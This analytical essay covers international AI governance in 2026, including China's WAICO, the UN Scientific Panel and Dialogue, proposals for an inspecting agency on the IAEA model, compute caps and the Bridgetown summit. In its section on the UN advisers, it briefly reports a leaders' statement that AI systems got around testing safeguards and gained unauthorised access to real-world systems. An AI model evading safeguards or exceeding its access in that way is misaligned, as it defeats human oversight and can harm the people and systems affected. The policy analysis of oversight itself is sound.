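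Neither the foreign ministry's summary nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) explains how WAICO's members will vote, who will fund it, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. These details matter for a body that promises equality. If China hosts the secretariat and supplies most of the budget, a small member could have the same formal rights as China but very little influence over what the organisation does.

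The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call a move like this "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike an existing institution build a new one to contest its rules, instead of working only from within. Germany and its partners did something similar in 2009 when they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables. Guey and colleagues, writing in June 2026, before the signing, apply the concept to WAICO. They think WAICO is well placed to compete with the Western groups, but they find it fits best as a place where developing countries could agree on a common position and carry it into wider forums, including the UN.

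They support this reading with their orientation index, which is a text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scores +2.0, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0.0, and the Hiroshima Process −1.5. Of the fifteen instruments and bodies they coded, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combine universal membership with a strong leaning towards sovereignty and development.

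The index counts rights and safety on the same side, so it cannot be used to test whether they go together. A treaty with strict limits on dangerous models and no mention of human rights would get the same score as one with the opposite priorities. China's action plan lists safety among its principles, and governments that disagree about free speech may still agree about the risk of losing control of an AI system. The index also has three positive terms and two negative ones. A text that gave full weight to all five would score +1, so zero is not a neutral point.

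UNESCO's recommendation is open to all, makes development a central aim and scores +1.0 on the index. China's 2023 declaration scores +1.5. The claim that WAICO fills an empty niche depends on treating these scores as different positions. Guey and colleagues have a substantive reason to do so, which is that UNESCO anchors its work in human rights, but that reason does not come from the index.

Their forecasts are more useful because the signing allows a first check. They expected WAICO's members to come mostly from developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, and the list of founders largely bears this out. They also expected no political conditions on entry. Summaries of the agreement mention none, and the founders include countries as politically different as Brazil and Belarus. Finally, they expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, but at least two countries,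 Brazil and Serbia, belong to both.

### The United States' objection

The United States proposed one of the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024, but under President Trump it has opposed a governing role for the UN. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He preferred cooperation between sovereign nations to management by international bureaucracies.

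The objection came to a recorded vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The American position was isolated, but the number of governments on each side is a poor guide to which of them can make a rule work. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power counted in the Panel's own figures.

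The Panel publishes assessments and the Dialogue hosts discussions. Neither can give a company an order, so "centralized control" is the wrong description of what the UN has built. The Advisory Body wrote that a policy dialogue "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI". The objection has more force as a worry about what these bodies might lead to, because the Advisory Body also said that AI might one day require monitoring and enforcement, and governments that oppose this have a reason to resist early.

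Washington has been willing to discuss AI with China, its main rival. In September 2026 the two governments announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

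Such talks appeal to people worried mainly about frontier AI because they involve the two governments with authority over most of the leading developers and can cover military uses, which the UN Panel cannot. But they exclude more than 190 other states, which may learn of a deal only from what one side chooses to tell reporters.

### Legitimacy and reach

Supporters of a universal forum reply that rules made without most states lack both legitimacy and reach. Their legitimacy argument is that people affected by a decision should have some part in it. The Advisory Body considered it unjustifiable for a few companies and countries to decide how AI develops when its effects fall on everyone. This argument applies even if the excluded countries would not improve the technical quality of the rules.

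Formal membership is not necessarily enough. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chairs the Dialogue, said in an interview for Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that developing countries fear falling too far behind ever to catch up. A country with no specialists to test a model or assess a proposed standard can attend every session and still depend on others' advice. The Panel's assessments may help because they give small delegations evidence that comes from neither a developer nor a rival government.

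A universal forum includes governments that imprison their critics, and a text acceptable to all its members may protect citizens poorly. UNESCO's recommendation is evidence that such a forum can still agree on language about human rights. Governments that endorse this language may not respect those rights, but the same doubt applies to like-minded groups now that Saudi Arabia has endorsed the OECD principles.

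The argument from reach is that rules work better when they cover every state. The Advisory Body maintained that AI governance must be global to prevent arms races and a race to the bottom on safety, and to deal with incidents that cross borders. How convincing this is depends on what the rules are for. If the aim is to control the training of the most capable models, the Panel's figures suggest that an agreement between two countries would cover most of it, and a forum of 193 states would add little except pressure on those two. The case for wide membership is much stronger for rules on how AI is used. A fraud run with an AI agent can begin in one country, use servers in a second and target victims in a third, so the police need cooperation from all three.

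Models that anyone can download strengthen the case. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), people can run it in any country with suitable computers, including countries that had no say in the developer's safety rules. Chinese companies have released many of the leading models of this kind, so a group that excludes China has little influence over them before their release. A universal forum includes China, though the Dialogue cannot yet require anything of developers in any country.

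## The case for an agency with power to inspect

Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Global Dialogue gives anyone the right to enter a data centre or stop a company from training a model. Many people who worry about advanced AI see this as the main weakness of both. If a company loses control of a very capable system, or sells one that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the victims may live in countries that took every precaution. Careless developers can ignore a voluntary code that careful ones follow, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause such a disaster. On this view, somebody has to set limits for every developer and check that they keep to them.

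*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats dangerous capabilities as an externality, a harm that a developer imposes on outsiders. Governments may regulate too weakly because leading in AI brings large advantages and rivals may not hold back. Three of the eleven people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so interest in international oversight did not come only from the industry's critics.

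By 2026, official bodies and company chiefs were giving similar warnings. The UN's Scientific Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called badly managed AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole (Jamaica Gleaner, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The industry disagrees on how to respond. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown that month, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

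### Four institutions, three years on

Ho and colleagues listed the jobs that international bodies might do and grouped them into four institutions. They left open whether governments should create new organisations or give the work to existing ones.

The first, a Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the science for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. Two bodies now do this. The Bletchley summit set up one to write the International AI Safety Report, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts, and the other is the UN's Scientific Panel. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

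Ho and colleagues expected such a commission to struggle with limited research and with politics. For comparison, they noted that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Both worries were reasonable, since the UN Panel has since reported large gaps in the evidence and the United States voted against appointing its members. Ho and colleagues also suspected that a less formal panel might keep up with the technology better than one built for broad political representation, and governments now have both kinds.

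An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring methods. In the least intrusive, participants report on themselves. In a more intrusive version, an international body checks whether each country has adopted and enforced good rules. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and examine them. Ho and colleagues warn that agreement gets harder to reach as monitoring gets more intrusive.

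International AI governance in 2026 is still weak. There are many standards, and companies report on their own practices under the Hiroshima code, but the OECD does not verify these reports. The EU's AI Act comes closest to real supervision by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models sold in the EU, but no worldwide body has a comparable power.

The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that cannot afford their own. It is modeled on Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccines for poor countries. It could also offer access as a reward to states that accept safety rules. No such body exists, and the UN's proposed fund for AI would have paid for something smaller, such as shared computing for small and medium-sized models. One difficulty is that a general-purpose system capable of defending a country's networks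 may also be capable of attacking another country's, so distributing it widely spreads both abilities.

The last proposal, an AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together in one well-equipped institution, like the particle-physics laboratory CERN. National AI safety institutes have formed a network to compare testing methods, but they have no joint laboratory. Ho and colleagues doubted that companies would give outsiders deep access to their most valuable models, and thought the project might draw safety researchers away from the firms where they are most useful. Of all the proposals, this is the one whose absence matters least, because a network of institutes can do some of the same work without moving researchers out of those firms.

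### Certifying countries and using trade as leverage

An agency needs a way to make states join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the four-institution paper, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's regulators enforced the agreed standards. Members would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

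Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and governments can close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says countries benefit from complying because a plane can fly from New York to Geneva without a new safety audit. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, operates without a treaty. Governments review one another, and a poor review damages a country's reputation with banks and investors.

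For AI, certification would leave most inspections to national regulators, who already have legal powers over the companies. It would also put pressure on countries outside the agreement, but how much would depend on how badly each side needs the other's market. A group of European and Asian countries could probably do without AI from a small uncertified state, but would find it very hard to give up American AI. Customs officers also cannot stop people from downloading a model, and the scheme does not cover military AI.

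Two leaders raised weaker forms of this leverage in November 2026. President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". A developer could decline to sell in a market as small as Barbados, but would find it much harder to refuse the same condition from the EU.

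### What the UN's advisers wrote about an agency

The Advisory Body had instructions to consider an international AI agency, and in 2024 it decided against recommending one. It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with the power to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. These reasons, one about evidence and the other about politics, could change independently.

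The Advisory Body also described what might change its mind. It named three possible thresholds:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024

It then listed what an agency might do: set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. These functions closely resemble those of Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization, with emergency response added. The two sides therefore disagree more about when to create an agency than about what it would do.

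The first threshold is close and has arguably been passed. It requires only a "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, and the Scientific Panel found in 2026 that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by national leaders, refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. But the Advisory Body set no measurable test and left any decision to member states, so a government that opposes an agency can always reply that the threshold has not been reached. The Advisory Body itself warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

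### The comparison with atomic energy

Supporters of an agency often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Through the IAEA, countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for guaranteeing that they will not use it for weapons. Inspectors check compliance, and the Security Council can act against a country that cheats. According to the Advisory Body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

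The Advisory Body doubted that the model used for nuclear energy would work for AI. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and a well-defined set of processes, and governments control much of the equipment. AI has many uses, and private companies build the most capable systems. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to make and difficult to hide, but the Advisory Body expected neither to be true of weapons that use AI. It added that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes had not worked as intended.

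Supporters reply that an agency could monitor the hardware. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that are expensive and hard to conceal. Ho and colleagues point out that only a few countries host the cloud industry and the supply chain for chips. They suggest that oversight of data centres could reveal large training runs, and that automated checks might let inspectors examine a run without learning a company's or state's secrets. The Scientific Panel's finding that computing power is concentrated in the United States and China supports their case, because inspectors would need access to relatively few places.

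This answers only part of the Advisory Body's objection. Training a frontier model is expensive and visible, like enriching uranium, but using a finished model is neither. Training also gets cheaper over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the cost of the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of computing today would need $1 million in four years. An agency that watched the largest data centres might catch the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss later ones. It would do more to give others time to prepare defences than to provide permanent control.

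Politics may be a bigger obstacle than detection. The IAEA's full safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspection on easier terms. An AI agency would have to begin with the two strongest countries, both of which can veto Security Council action. Governments eventually agreed to a full ban on chemical weapons with inspections, but it took them from the first Hague convention in 1899 until 1993. They also banned biological weapons but failed to agree on a system of verification.

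### The campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Some groups want governments to prohibit the most dangerous AI development. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has support from AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, as well as from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The text on *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. It would also require independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people may be unable to control.

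A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so campaigners such as ControlAI and Pause AI seek an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlines one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing anyone could use to train a model. Members would track AI chips, verify how their owners used them, and outlaw some kinds of research. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and that technical advances could make the limits less effective.

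Inspectors could check a cap on computing more easily than a general safety code, because they can count computing. But the cap is a stand-in for superintelligence, which nobody can measure in advance, and governments would have to lower it repeatedly as training methods improved. The ban on research would be even harder to check, since researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre. A state that kept the agreement would also risk a rival cheating. This risk is one of the conditions on which Dafoe thought, in 2018, that AI compared badly with other fields.

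Other proposals stop short of a general halt. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists meeting through the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked governments to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked for a government agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with means of enforcement. With less than a month left, governments have not reached one.

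### One institution or many

Even people who want strong rules disagree about whether one organisation should oversee them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) used the history of other international regimes to set out the trade-offs. A central body would have more political weight and would save governments the expense of following many separate talks, but it might be slow and hard to reform, and strict rules would discourage states from joining. Its design would determine whether it kept policies consistent and stopped governments from shopping for a friendlier forum. Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

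Later events support several of these points. allAfrica reports that, according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is hard to reconcile with nearly every state's support for UNESCO's recommendation, but it fits the claim that small governments can more easily attend a single well-known forum. The trade-off between strict rules and wide membership also looks real, since the EU has detailed binding rules for 27 countries, while nothing adopted by the whole General Assembly is binding.

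The evidence on speed is more mixed. The UN's Panel and Dialogue were slow to start, but China's WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year. A new organisation can evidently move fast when one powerful state drives it and its founding text places few obligations on members. Forum shopping has happened, with China founding its own organisation and the United States preferring direct talks with Beijing. A central agency would probably not have prevented either, given that Washington voted against a panel that only writes reports.

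Roberts and colleagues (2024) argued that, given such rivalry, governments should strengthen the institutions they have. They reasoned that a new body would take years to negotiate and would suffer from the same disputes that weaken existing ones. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, similarly favours a distributed network of institutions over a central authority. Supporters can point to the OECD, which merged its work with the Global Partnership on AI and wrote a definition that European lawmakers adopted, as evidence that separate bodies can coordinate on wording. However, the OECD's reporting system still excludes Chinese developers. Strengthening existing bodies has been more achievable than creating a new one, but so far it has not given any of them the power to inspect that safety-focused advocates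 want.

States could compromise by agreeing on general principles first and adding stricter rules subject by subject. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would work this way, with separate protocols for the most urgent problems, including one on global safety and security risks. States could join the convention without accepting every protocol at once. The risk is that the United States or China would join but stay out of the most important protocol.

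### The Bridgetown summit

In autumn 2026 governments moved closer to the safety-focused position. On 21 September the Finnish president's office published the leaders' call for control of frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This proposal is far closer to the Governance Organization of 2023 than anything in the OECD principles or the Hiroshima code is.

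The list published that day covers 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, so support for the idea is no longer limited to Western countries. But none of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the original list, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would need them.

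Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Express Tribune quotes Guterres asking member states to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight". In another passage from the same day, reported by allAfrica, he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, which a government could do by attending a meeting.

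Secretary-General Guterres's framework would include several elements taken from safety-focused proposals, such as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He even said that AI models cannot develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, which is close to the reasoning behind a pause.

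Guterres's outline has no enforceable parts. He did not say who would carry out the oversight, whether they could enter a data centre, or what would happen to a developer that failed a review. The outline sets no limit on training, no capability threshold that would halt development, and no penalty for a state that stayed out. "Independent oversight" could mean anything from an expert committee that reads companies' reports to an agency with inspectors.

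The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focused on funding AI capacity in developing countries. According to Xinhua, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) to give every country a basic level of computing power. This resembles the benefits the IAEA offers states in exchange for inspection. But the pools would give states a new reason to submit to inspection only if access depended on accepting safety rules.

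The United States remains the hardest country to persuade. Technology executives whom President Trump hosted in September agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, and The Express Tribune describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while Washington and Beijing compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen a successor when the summit closed. He gave governments a year to agree, and the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027, falls about halfway through that year.
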